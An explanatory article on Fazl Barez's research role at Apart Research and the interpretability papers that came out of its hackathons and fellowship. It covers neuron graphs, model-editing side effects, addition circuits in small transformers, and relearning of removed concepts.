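# Fazl Barez at Apart Research: the research role and the Apart Lab papers

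## Apart Research, its fellowship, and the post Barez held

Apart Research is a non-profit that works on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It runs weekend hackathons and a remote fellowship, Apart Lab, which helps newcomers turn a hackathon project into a research paper. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, was Apart's co-director and head of research around 2023, and co-wrote several of the fellowship's early papers.

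Esben Kran founded Apart in 2022. According to *Esben Kran*, a short biography from Apart Research, he had gone to the San Francisco Bay Area that year to look for work on brain-computer interfaces but changed his mind after talking with AI safety researchers. Apart held its first hackathon in November 2022. It called these events Alignment Jams at first and sprints later.

### From a weekend to a paper

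Each sprint ran over one weekend, online and at local sites, and had a theme such as interpretability, model evaluations or governance. The larger ones drew about 60 to 150 people, who formed teams and submitted a project at the end. Local groups found the venue and the participants, while Apart provided the questions, speakers and judges. Renan Araujo ran one of these events in April 2023, with about 30 people, for an organisation that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian students. He wrote that preparing all of that alone would have been too much for his group, in a comment on Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a mid-2023 request on the funding site Manifund.

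In another Manifund proposal, from about December 2023, Apart Research counted 19 sprints, 1,248 participants and 209 projects since the first event. Apart's staff flagged projects that they thought could help someone do harm, or withdrew them from public view, and by mid-2023 they had dealt with two major cases.

Most projects ended with the weekend sprint. Apart invited the teams it found most promising into Apart Lab, and planned to judge candidates on their research and teamwork during the sprint and a trial period afterwards. By the end of 2023, Apart had 24 fellows, compared with more than 1,000 sprint participants that year.

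The fellowship lasted three to six months and did not require fellows to move to London or Berkeley. Fellows ran their own projects and were first authors on their papers, a position that in machine learning usually goes to whoever did most of the work. Apart provided research guidance and project management, set deadlines, and arranged internal peer review of drafts. It published results unless they violated its policy on hazardous information. An undergraduate quoted in Apart's December proposal said it took this support to get from "a rough hackathon submission" to a conference paper. Apart was short of money and was still asking funders for $1,000 per fellow in stipends and $10,000 for about 200 hours from outside senior mentors. By spring 2025 it had added a four-week stage between the sprint and the fellowship, called the Studio, in which teams developed their idea into a research proposal.

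Araujo, who gave about $5,000, wondered whether Apart cared too much about publishing when the work might not be very good, though he granted that conferences and journals would provide outside criticism. Kran replied that academic publication was underrated as a way to train researchers, because it imposes deadlines and ends in a product. Another funder asked how anyone could know that a fellow who later got a research job would not have got one anyway. Apart answered that a first-author, peer-reviewed paper is close to a necessity for most research careers, and that its fellows were less likely to produce one without help. It admitted that evidence for the second claim was "harder to come by" and relied on what fellows had reported about themselves. Apart had chosen those fellows for their promise, so their reports cannot separate the effect of its help from the effect of selection.

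### The terms the papers use

Much of what the fellows wrote in 2023 was on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a layer of neurons then processes the result. Each neuron has an activation, a number that rises or falls with the input. The small model in *Neuron to Graph* (2023), by Foote, Nanda and colleagues, had more than 18,000 neurons, with 3,072 in each of its six blocks. One of them responded to the word "except" when certain other words came before it. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task, such as supplying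 the next month when a text lists the months in order.

### Barez's titles

On his homepage, where the latest news item dates from 9 December 2023, Barez described himself as "Co-Director and Head of research at Apart Research". The Oxford Martin School, his present employer, lists him as a former "Co-Director and Advisor" in its staff biography, *Dr Fazl Barez*. Apart's own proposal from about December 2023, however, does not mention him. It names Kran as director and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, a physicist by training who had already written a paper with Barez, as co-director.

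Apart Research described its leadership to funders at least four times between 2023 and 2025, and the line-up was different each time. It gave Barez his fullest title in an application to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander.

| Funding document | Kran | Barez | Hoelscher-Obermaier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, mid-2023 | CEO | CTO | not listed |
| Apart Research, about December 2023 | Director | not listed | Co-director |
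| Apart Research, ACX Grants 2024 | Director | Co-director & Research Director | Research Lead |
| Apart Research, spring 2025 | Co-founder and advisor | not listed | Research Director |

The December proposal and the ACX application are hard to reconcile, though they were probably written close together, since the application links to the proposal and both set targets for the first half of 2024. The proposal leaves out more than Barez's title. Its list of places where Apart's team had worked before, written for funders, had ARC Evals (an AI testing group, now METR), Aarhus University, the University of Vienna and three start-ups. The list in the application also had Amazon and the University of Edinburgh, and Barez had been at both. So whoever drafted the application counted Barez as part of the team, while whoever drafted the proposal did not. One guess is that the proposal's drafter had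 only full-time leaders in mind, and another is that someone edited the page later.

The omission is still poor evidence that Barez was not co-director. He was already using the title before he finished his doctorate, which he had by December 2023. The Foresight Institute, which hosted his talk on interpreting neurons, billed him as "PhD student Edinburgh/Oxford and Co-director at Apart". The biography on that talk page is in the first person, though, so it rests on Barez's word, as the homepage does. The ACX application is stronger evidence, because there Apart itself called him its research director. "CTO", the mid-2023 title, looks like a very small organisation's loose labelling, since nothing else ties Barez to a technology role there.

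### When the post began and ended

The affiliations on Barez's papers narrow the dates a little. In April 2023, *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023), a paper on safe exploration in reinforcement learning, listed only the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics for him. That paper had nothing to do with Apart, so the absence proves little. In May 2023, *Neuron to Graph* and *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) both listed him as a member of Apart, Edinburgh and Oxford, so he had joined Apart by then. He may well have been involved earlier, because the experiments in the second paper began at an Apart hackathon, but working on a hackathon project is not the same as holding a post.

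It is less clear when Barez left the post. The latest paper to list him at Apart seems to be *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), from January 2024, which also lists him at Oxford. Researchers often credit the place where they did the work even after leaving it, so he may already have left by then. By spring 2025 he was neither on Apart's staff list nor among its five advisers. On a later version of his homepage, with news up to October 2025, he described the Apart post in the past tense and kept the title "Head of Research".

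The Org's *Fazl Barez*, an undated page on a site that collects company charts, instead lists him as Apart's current head of research and his RAND fellowship as finished. It also lists his PhD as from Oxford, whereas *Fazl Barez* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge centre where he is an affiliate, lists it as from the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. The Org's page is not a reliable source for dates.

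Neither Apart nor Barez appears to have announced his arrival or departure, and the month of each remains unknown. The Oxford Martin School's term "Advisor" might refer to a period after he stepped back from running things. That would fit an unannounced departure during 2024, but no dated source confirms it.

The spring 2025 proposal is the earliest dated document that names Hoelscher-Obermaier as research director, so the title passed to him at some point after the ACX application. Before that he was research lead, and in an undated forum profile he called himself "co-director and research lead". In another undated profile, Mentoring Club's *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*, he wrote: "I'm responsible for Apart Lab." That statement matters more than any of the titles to the question of who shaped the fellowship, because it means he ran the programme when he wrote it. There is no record of whether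 he already ran it in 2023, when Barez was head of research and the first papers came out.

Later in 2025 Apart Research announced that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive while it looked for a successor. Hoelscher-Obermaier and the research engineer Jaime Raldúa made up the rest of the leadership team, which did not include Barez.

### One post among several

Apart was very small when Barez was there. In answer to a funder's question about its results, Apart said it had the equivalent of two full-time staff for much of 2023. It then grew to four, adding one person in leadership and two half-time assistants. Apart did not name the first two. If Kran was one of them, Barez, Hoelscher-Obermaier and anyone else shared the equivalent of one full-time position.

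Barez also had roles outside Apart Research. In mid-2023 he was finishing his doctorate between Edinburgh and Oxford, and Apart Research described him as a fellow of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He also worked with AI Safety Hub, which helps people enter the field, and advised an effective altruism group in Edinburgh. By December he was a research fellow in the Torr Vision Group, Philip Torr's machine learning laboratory at Oxford, where he led the safety research. At the same time, he was a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, the American policy research organisation, and was affiliated with the Cambridge centre.

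Some of these commitments took more time than others. The Future of Life Institute connection probably took little, because the institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, where he has a profile, is a public list of researchers who want AI to be safe. A doctorate would normally fill a working week, and so would a research fellowship with a team to lead. In the biography for his Foresight talk, Barez listed Apart, along with AI Safety Hub, among the organisations he helped to run "outside research". All of this suggests that his post at Apart was part-time, perhaps a few hours a week at some periods and more near a deadline, though neither he nor Apart has published his hours or his pay.

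Barez's part-time role mattered to Apart, which had few academic credentials of its own. In its ACX application, Apart Research listed its leaders' "close ties and affiliations" with the Future of Life Institute, the Cambridge centre, the Turing Institute, the Torr Vision Group and PIBBSS, an AI safety fellowship. Barez had positions at the first four, and the last was Hoelscher-Obermaier's affiliation. Barez's connections also appear on the fellows' papers. Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh co-authored *Neuron to Graph* and the study of relearned concepts, and Torr co-authored a third paper, on how human feedback changes a language model. A newcomer from a weekend hackathon would have had trouble recruiting either of them, and Barez, who worked at both their universities, is the likeliest link.

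## Two hackathon entries that became papers

From 11 to 13 November 2022, Apart ran a hackathon on mechanistic interpretability, online and in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. About 70 people submitted work. Apart Research's event page, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists 25 entries and names Kran and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, as hosts alongside Apart. Participants rated the projects, and then Kran and Nanda chose the winners. The organisers thanked Barez, who was not a judge, together with the people who ran the local sites.

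Two of the four winning entries became papers with Barez as last author, a position usually given to a senior researcher. Alex Foote wrote one entry alone, and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who later led research at Apart, wrote the other entry with two teammates.

### Foote's neuron graphs

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. This is slow because the passages are long and most of their text has nothing to do with the neuron. Foote wrote a program that cut a passage down to the shortest piece that still activated the neuron about as strongly. The program then used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to swap each remaining word for likely alternatives, and measured the activation again.

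One of Foote's examples was neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an eight-layer model, which responded to the code that marks a figure in a scientific article. The shortened piece of text began with a full stop, a closing square bracket and the figure's identifier, and it gave an activation of 2.90. The activation fell to 0.04 without the full stop and the bracket, and to 0.02 with "thumb" in place of the identifier. Changes at the end of the piece made no difference.

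Nanda called the project "really awesome" but raised an objection that probably explains that last result. The model was autoregressive, meaning it processed text from left to right, so a neuron's activation on one token could not depend on any later token. He therefore called cutting or swapping words after the point of highest activation "totally meaningless".

The published method does not have this fault. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, a short first version from April, gave Nanda's reason for discarding the sentences after the activating token. In *Neuron to Graph*, the fuller paper that followed in May, they cut the text exactly at that token and changed only words before it. The method has four steps:

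1. Find the token on which the neuron's activation is highest and delete everything else. Put the preceding tokens back one at a time, from right to left, until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full passage.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a blank and measure the activation again. If the activation is $a$ with the token and $a_{\text{masked}}$ without it, the token's importance is $1 - a_{\text{masked}}/a$. A token that the neuron cannot do without scores close to 1.
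3. Ask DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for likely substitutes for each important token. Keep every new piece of text that still gives at least half the activation.
4. Merge all the pieces into a tree, with the activating tokens at the top and the words that came before them on the branches below. Turn unimportant tokens into wildcards, and store at the end of each branch the activation to predict.

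(The formula in step 2 is from the April version. The May paper has the fraction upside down, apparently by mistake, because the explanation beside it fits the April formula.)

To predict the neuron's activation on new text, the program looks up each token in the tree and then works backwards through the ones before it. If they match a whole branch, it outputs the activation stored there. Otherwise it outputs zero. This made it possible to measure how accurate an explanation of a neuron was, whereas the hackathon entry had relied on two case studies.

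Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. For comparison, they used two lookup tables. One stores the tokens that activated the neuron and ignores context, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

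| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Lookup without context | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Lookup with five tokens of context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs had the best balance of precision and recall in every layer, but in the last layer most of the firings they predicted did not happen. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to broader ideas, which many different words can express, and a graph of exact words captures only some of those words.

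Even these scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. The test passages came from the same top 20 as the others, so they included only text that activates the neuron very strongly. The model also used SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons from firing at once and so pushes each towards a single meaning. Foote and colleagues expected the method to do worse on ordinary transformers.

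Because the graphs were structured data, the researchers could also search and compare them. They found a neuron that responded to almost any token as long as it was part of a repeated sequence, and 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same behaviour.

Kran and Barez then worked with Albert Garde on *DeepDecipher*, a website for browsing results of this kind, which they presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023). Users could pick a neuron and see its graph, the passages that activated it most and, for two models, a description written by GPT-4. The site covered 25 models but had graphs for only one, the six-layer model from the paper. A search for "apple" in that model found eight neurons, five about the company, two about the fruit and one unclear. DeepDecipher contained no new method, and its makers had barely tested whether it was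 useful in practice.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders, and partly back

When *Neuron to Graph* came out, many researchers already doubted that single neurons were the right thing to study. Some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Foote and colleagues found one whose graph had three separate parts, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase. The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. If so, even a perfect graph of one neuron would describe a mixture of concepts.

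Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, as did later Apart fellows who studied human feedback. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether the features had simple and precise explanations. Checking precision with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, and an existing GPT-4-based score could give high marks to explanations that were too broad. One feature responded to "stop" only in "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" scored well.

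So they used what they called "an improved version" of Neuron to Graph, applied to features instead of neurons. For each feature, they looked for the shortest run of tokens that still activated it, tried replacing tokens with wildcards, and checked whether the position in the text mattered. They did not include a step for suggesting substitute words. They used the resulting explanations to compare their own autoencoder design with an older one. Recall was more than 1.5 times as high with their design, and precision was only slightly lower. They also replaced the features' activations in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, with those the explanations predicted, and measured how well the model still predicted text.

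Gao and colleagues chose the method because it took little compute, and they noted that it captures only "very simple patterns". Their use of it is good evidence that the method was practical, but much weaker evidence that it explains what a network is doing. They also relied on a feature the paper had added to Foote's entry, explanations that make predictions and can therefore be scored.

In 2026 some researchers returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them directly. In October Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had started the 2023 OpenAI project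 that produced the GPT-4 descriptions on DeepDecipher. That project had rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He now estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one recent open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In his view, the apparent jumble of things a neuron responds to comes mostly from the neuron branching out from what it first detected. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

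Cammarata called this a working hypothesis and said the exact figure depends on the thresholds chosen. Measurements followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a model's expert layers, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Neuron to Graph uses only the text that activates a neuron, so it would probably draw this one as two unconnected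 parts.

Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, disputed Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage. In the most specific reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron can be interpreted, there might still be far too many to go through.

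The return to neurons is also only partial. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from completely reverse-engineering models to work more immediately useful for safety. The new results weaken the objection that Neuron to Graph explains the wrong thing by explaining neurons, but they don't address its reliance on exact words. Tigges and colleagues instead had AI agents write their descriptions in ordinary language.

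### Loud facts

The other entry was about model editing, which changes a trained model's weights so that it states a different fact, without retraining it. A method called ROME does this with one small change to a single layer. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher used ROME to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They found that the edit also affected the model's output on unrelated text, and they called such edits "loud facts". Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome".

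*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both ROME and CounterFact, a test meant to catch side effects. CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model one by one, each with prompts about similar subjects for which the answer should stay the same. If the edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, for example, the model should still give French for Montesquieu. But a loud fact shows up only when the prompt mentions the subject of the edit, and these prompts do not mention Darrieux, so the test misses it. At the hackathon, the team proposed a harder test and predicted that it would expose the problem.

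For the paper, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built that test, CounterFact+. It puts the edited statement before every prompt, so "The native language of Montesquieu is" now follows a sentence giving Darrieux's mother tongue as English. They tested three editing methods, ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers) and FT-L (a simple baseline that retrains one layer and limits how far its weights can move). The score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one.

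| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first row shows that even without an edit, GPT-J's score falls by 20 points, probably because models tend to repeat a word they have just seen. The extra sentence is therefore partly responsible for ROME's fall of 46 points and MEMIT's of 42, and a little over half of each fall is attributable to the edit. For FT-L, only about 5 points are attributable to the edit.

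This score compares just two answers, the correct one and the edited one. After the Louvre edit, mentioning the Louvre also made "Vatican" more likely, and the score cannot register that. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token $w$ before the edit, $P(w)$, and after it, $P^*(w)$:

$$\sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

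The result is zero if the edit changed nothing and increases with the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Another advantage, which the paper does not mention, is that both models receive the same prompt, so the extra sentence alone cannot produce a difference between them. On GPT-J, the divergence was about 5 times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME, 11 times for MEMIT and 1.6 times for FT-L. The edits therefore have real side effects that the longer prompts alone do not explain.

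CounterFact+ is still not a pure test for loud facts, because the added sentence contains the new answer as well as the subject, whereas "Louvre is cool" contains only the subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also tested one edit at a time, although MEMIT is designed to make thousands at once. FT-L's edits carry over less well to rephrased questions, so its good result does not make it the better editor.

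### Barez's part in the two papers

The central ideas of both papers were in the hackathon entries. Foote had the shortening and the substitute words, and Hoelscher-Obermaier's team had loud facts and a plan for the harder test. Nanda encouraged both projects when he judged them. He offered to talk to Foote about making a more robust tool, and wrote of the other project that he would be "excited to see this written up publicly". Nanda became the second author of Foote's paper, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues thanked him for discussions.

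Between entry and paper, Foote's project gained the graphs, the scores, the comparison with lookup tables and five co-authors. The editing project gained a full benchmark, the KL measure and tests of MEMIT in addition to ROME and fine-tuning. The paper left out the half of the entry that tested whether edits have logical consequences. The entry had found that they did not; for example, editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome did not make it place the Louvre in Italy. Hölscher moved from the author list to the acknowledgements, and Kran, Barez and Ioannis Konstas joined as authors.

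Barez seems to have done more for these papers than a last author who only gives advice. Foote and colleagues marked him and Foote as equal contributors in April and labelled both "Significant Contribution" in May. On the editing paper, he shares the equal-contribution mark with Hoelscher-Obermaier and Persson, and his Oxford address is the only one given for correspondence. The marks do not show who thought of the graph or the KL measure, ran the experiments or wrote the text, so no particular result can be credited to him.

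Barez's connections are easier to trace. He is the most likely link to Konstas, as he is to Cohen and Torr. The April version lists Konstas, who co-authored both papers, under the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. It already lists Barez at Apart, a month before the May papers.

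## What fellows found about arithmetic, sequences, feedback and deleted concepts

Foote and Hoelscher-Obermaier built general tools for studying language models. Several later fellows picked one narrow task instead and tried to explain how a network did it.

In *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Philip Quirke (2023) offered an explanation of why a small transformer trained to add five-digit numbers learns the digits of the answer at different times, each with its own sudden drop in error. Nanda and colleagues had trained such a model and noticed this pattern but had not explained it. A footnote confirms that Quirke wrote the paper at Apart's tenth Alignment Jam, the third on interpretability. *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023), apparently another entry from the same event, gives the dates as 14 to 16 July 2023.

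Quirke split column addition into small tasks and predicted that the network would learn the simple ones first, because the others depend on them. Adding the two digits in a column without carries gives the right answer digit about 50% of the time. Another 45% of cases need a carry from the column immediately to the right. In the last 5%, that column sums to nine and carries only because it receives a carry itself. Quirke proposed experiments to test this hypothesis but ran none, for lack of time and because of his "low level of knowledge of neural net analysis".

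### One stream per digit

Quirke and Barez (2023) did the testing in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. Both list Apart as an affiliation, and they thank Kran for the hackathon and Apart Lab for its support. They published the paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2024.

They trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions, far too few for it to succeed by memorising. Each digit was a separate token. The network wrote its answer from left to right, so it had to produce the leading digit first, whereas people start with the units because carries begin there.

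The paper kept the tasks from Quirke's note and renamed some of them:

| Sub-task | What it works out |
|---|---|
| Base Add | The last digit of a pair's sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2 |
| Make Carry 1 | Whether the pair sums to ten or more |
| Make Sum 9 | Whether the pair sums to exactly nine |
| Use Carry 1 | Adds 1 if the pair to the right made a carry |
| Use Sum 9 | Adds 1 if the pair to the right sums to nine and the pair beyond it made a carry |

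To calculate the thousands digit of the answer, the network uses three attention heads. The first does Base Add on the two thousands digits, which has ten possible results. The second checks whether the hundreds digits produce a carry, sum to nine or do neither, and the third checks whether the tens digits produce a carry. The layer of neurons turns each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into the right digit. The network then repeats the procedure for the next digit without keeping anything from the previous one, so it calculates each digit separately.

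Quirke and Barez tested this account with ablation, which means overwriting the output of one part of a network with an average or a zero and measuring the damage. They measured it as loss, which is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. A question and its answer took up 18 token positions. Ablating any of the first 11, or the last, left the loss at about 0.07, while ablating any of the other six raised it to between 0.32 and 1.18. Ablating the position where the network worked out the second answer digit mainly affected that digit. The network got only that digit wrong in 97 answers, and the next most common pattern of errors occurred 7 times.

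On questions without carries, ablating the Base Add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08, which is strong evidence for that head's role. The evidence for the two carry heads is weaker, and Quirke and Barez did not test the table of 60 combinations. They also had not worked out how the network handled the first two answer digits, for which it used more computation. But when they trained a second network with a different random start, training method and answer format, they found the same sub-tasks and weakness.

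*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), a separate study of small transformers, also found that carrying was a distinct step. Removing the final layer of neurons from one network trained on four-digit addition made every digit that needed a carry wrong. Adding the missing 1 by hand corrected them all.

### 445 + 555 by hand

The weakness appears when a carry has to pass through more than one nine. Here is the procedure from the ICLR paper applied to 445 + 555:

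| Column | Sum of its digits | Does the procedure add a carry? | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | No column to the right | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | Yes, the units made one | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | Yes, the tens sum to nine and the units made one | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | No, the hundreds sum to nine but the tens digits alone do not reach ten | 0 | 1 |

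The procedure gives 0 instead of 1000 because it checks only two columns to the right, and this carry started three columns away. It gets 45 + 55 = 100 right because that carry passes through only one nine.

The procedure fails on a five-digit sum when a carry starts in the units, tens or hundreds and the next two pairs of digits each sum to nine. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and 10 sum to nine, so the chance of failure is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%. This is close to the error rate of about 1% that Quirke later reported for this network.

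The ICLR paper's own evidence of the failure is less clear. During training, the loss fluctuated much more on questions with nines than on other questions. But these questions have the lowest final loss in the paper's table, under 0.001, compared with 0.021 for questions without carries. Quirke and Barez considered that table uninformative because some types of question were much more common than others.

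### Longer carries and subtraction

In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) fixed the problem by adding a second layer. Neither giving the one-layer network more attention heads nor training it on more of the hard sums had reduced the loss. The smallest network that reached 99.999% accuracy had two layers with three heads each.

This network sorts each column into three classes, according to whether its digits certainly make a carry, might make one because they sum to nine, or cannot make one. It then settles the uncertain columns. If $s_n$ is the sum of the digits in column $n$, counting from the units, the rule is:

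$$
\text{carry}_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_n \ge 10, \text{ or if } s_n = 9 \text{ and } \text{carry}_{n-1} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

In 445 + 555, the carry from the units causes one in the tens, which causes one in the hundreds, so the thousands digit is 1. The network computes this before it outputs the first digit.

For subtraction, Quirke and colleagues copied a trained addition network into a larger one, which they trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Many of the copied parts ended up doing both. In one example, the larger network used 48 copied nodes (a node is one attention head or one layer of neurons at one token position). Of these, 42 were active in addition, 40 in subtraction with a positive answer and 29 in subtraction with a negative answer. Resetting the copied parts to their original values every 100 training steps made the network less accurate,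 so the copied parts did need to change.

The study covered 44 networks in February 2025, 49 in October and 46 in a later revision. In that revision, 29 networks exceeded 99.99% accuracy, so the 99.999% figure describes the better ones. The February version lists all three authors at Apart, though that does not prove Barez was still there. The later revision lists none of them there.

The later revision also exposed a fault in the method. Quirke and colleagues switched off every node that their map of the network had left out. The network still chose correctly between adding and subtracting, but got some digits wrong in subtraction. The method had missed a group of heads that all did the same job, because removing any one of them made almost no difference. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, whereas restoring randomly chosen nodes did little until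 about 80 were restored. Quirke and colleagues ran their most thorough tests on only four networks.

### Months and numbers

The addition networks were trained only on arithmetic. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) instead examines whether ordinary language models use the same circuit to continue "1 2 3", "one two three" and "January February March". Lan and Barez list Apart as an affiliation.

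They began with GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, and prompts such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." They removed one part of the model at a time, replacing its activations with averages from scrambled sequences such as "8 1 4". They measured performance by how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the last item in the sequence. If performance stayed above 80% of the original, they left the part out permanently.

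Four heads and one layer of neurons did most of the explaining. Two early heads pick out the members of the sequence, a third passes this on to the end of the text, and a fourth concentrates on the latest member. A layer of neurons then produces the next one. Removing that layer cost more than 90% of performance. Removing three of the heads had these effects:

| Head removed | Digits | Number words | Months |
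|---|---|---|---|
| Finds members that are in order | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| Passes them to the end of the text | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| Concentrates on the latest member | −35% | −28% | −43% |

In Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, they found heads that behaved like the first and last of these. Removing the sequence circuits' heads from Llama also caused errors in 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% for random heads. Lan and colleagues concluded that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. But the comparison with random heads can't rule out that these heads matter for most kinds of text, in which case removing them would damage arithmetic too. The set of sequences was also small, since there are only twelve months, and the GPT-2 prompts were ones the model already completed correctly.

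### What feedback taught a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer, but the model may learn something other than the preference behind the ratings. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023, published at NeurIPS 2024), Luke Marks, Amir Abdullah and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to turn a trained model's activations into features. They then trained probes, which are simple models that read one quantity from a network's activations, to estimate from these features the feedback that a text would have received. A gap between the estimate and the real feedback would suggest that the model had not learned the intended preference.

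In one task, the feedback came from VADER, a program that scores words as positive or negative, so the researchers knew exactly what the model was supposed to learn. Human preferences don't come with a known set of correct scores. A gap is also hard to interpret, because the model, the autoencoder or the probe could be at fault. Even without a gap, the probe may have picked up information that the model never uses.

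Lan and colleagues cite the work under an earlier title about interpreting "reward models" inside language models. "Learned feedback patterns" is a more modest description and probably a better one, because a pattern that predicts feedback isn't necessarily a reward that the model pursues.

### Deleted concepts that came back

Lo and colleagues tested whether removing the neurons that hold a concept deletes it permanently. They trained three small language models to label names in text and ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained each model. Lo and Barez list Apart as an affiliation, and the paper thanks Kran for a hackathon and Apart Lab for its support.

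DistilBERT's F1 score for labelling all kinds of names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Place names had been most concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most concentrated two layers earlier. They tended to reappear in neurons that had responded to something similar. One neuron had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After retraining, it responded most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and still to "Bronze".

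The result is a useful warning about deleting dangerous knowledge by removing neurons. It is weaker than it looks, though, because the retraining used the same kind of labelled data, including place names, and so taught the model the deleted task again. It would have been more worrying if the concept had returned after training on something unrelated. Removing half the neurons is also a crude way to delete one concept.

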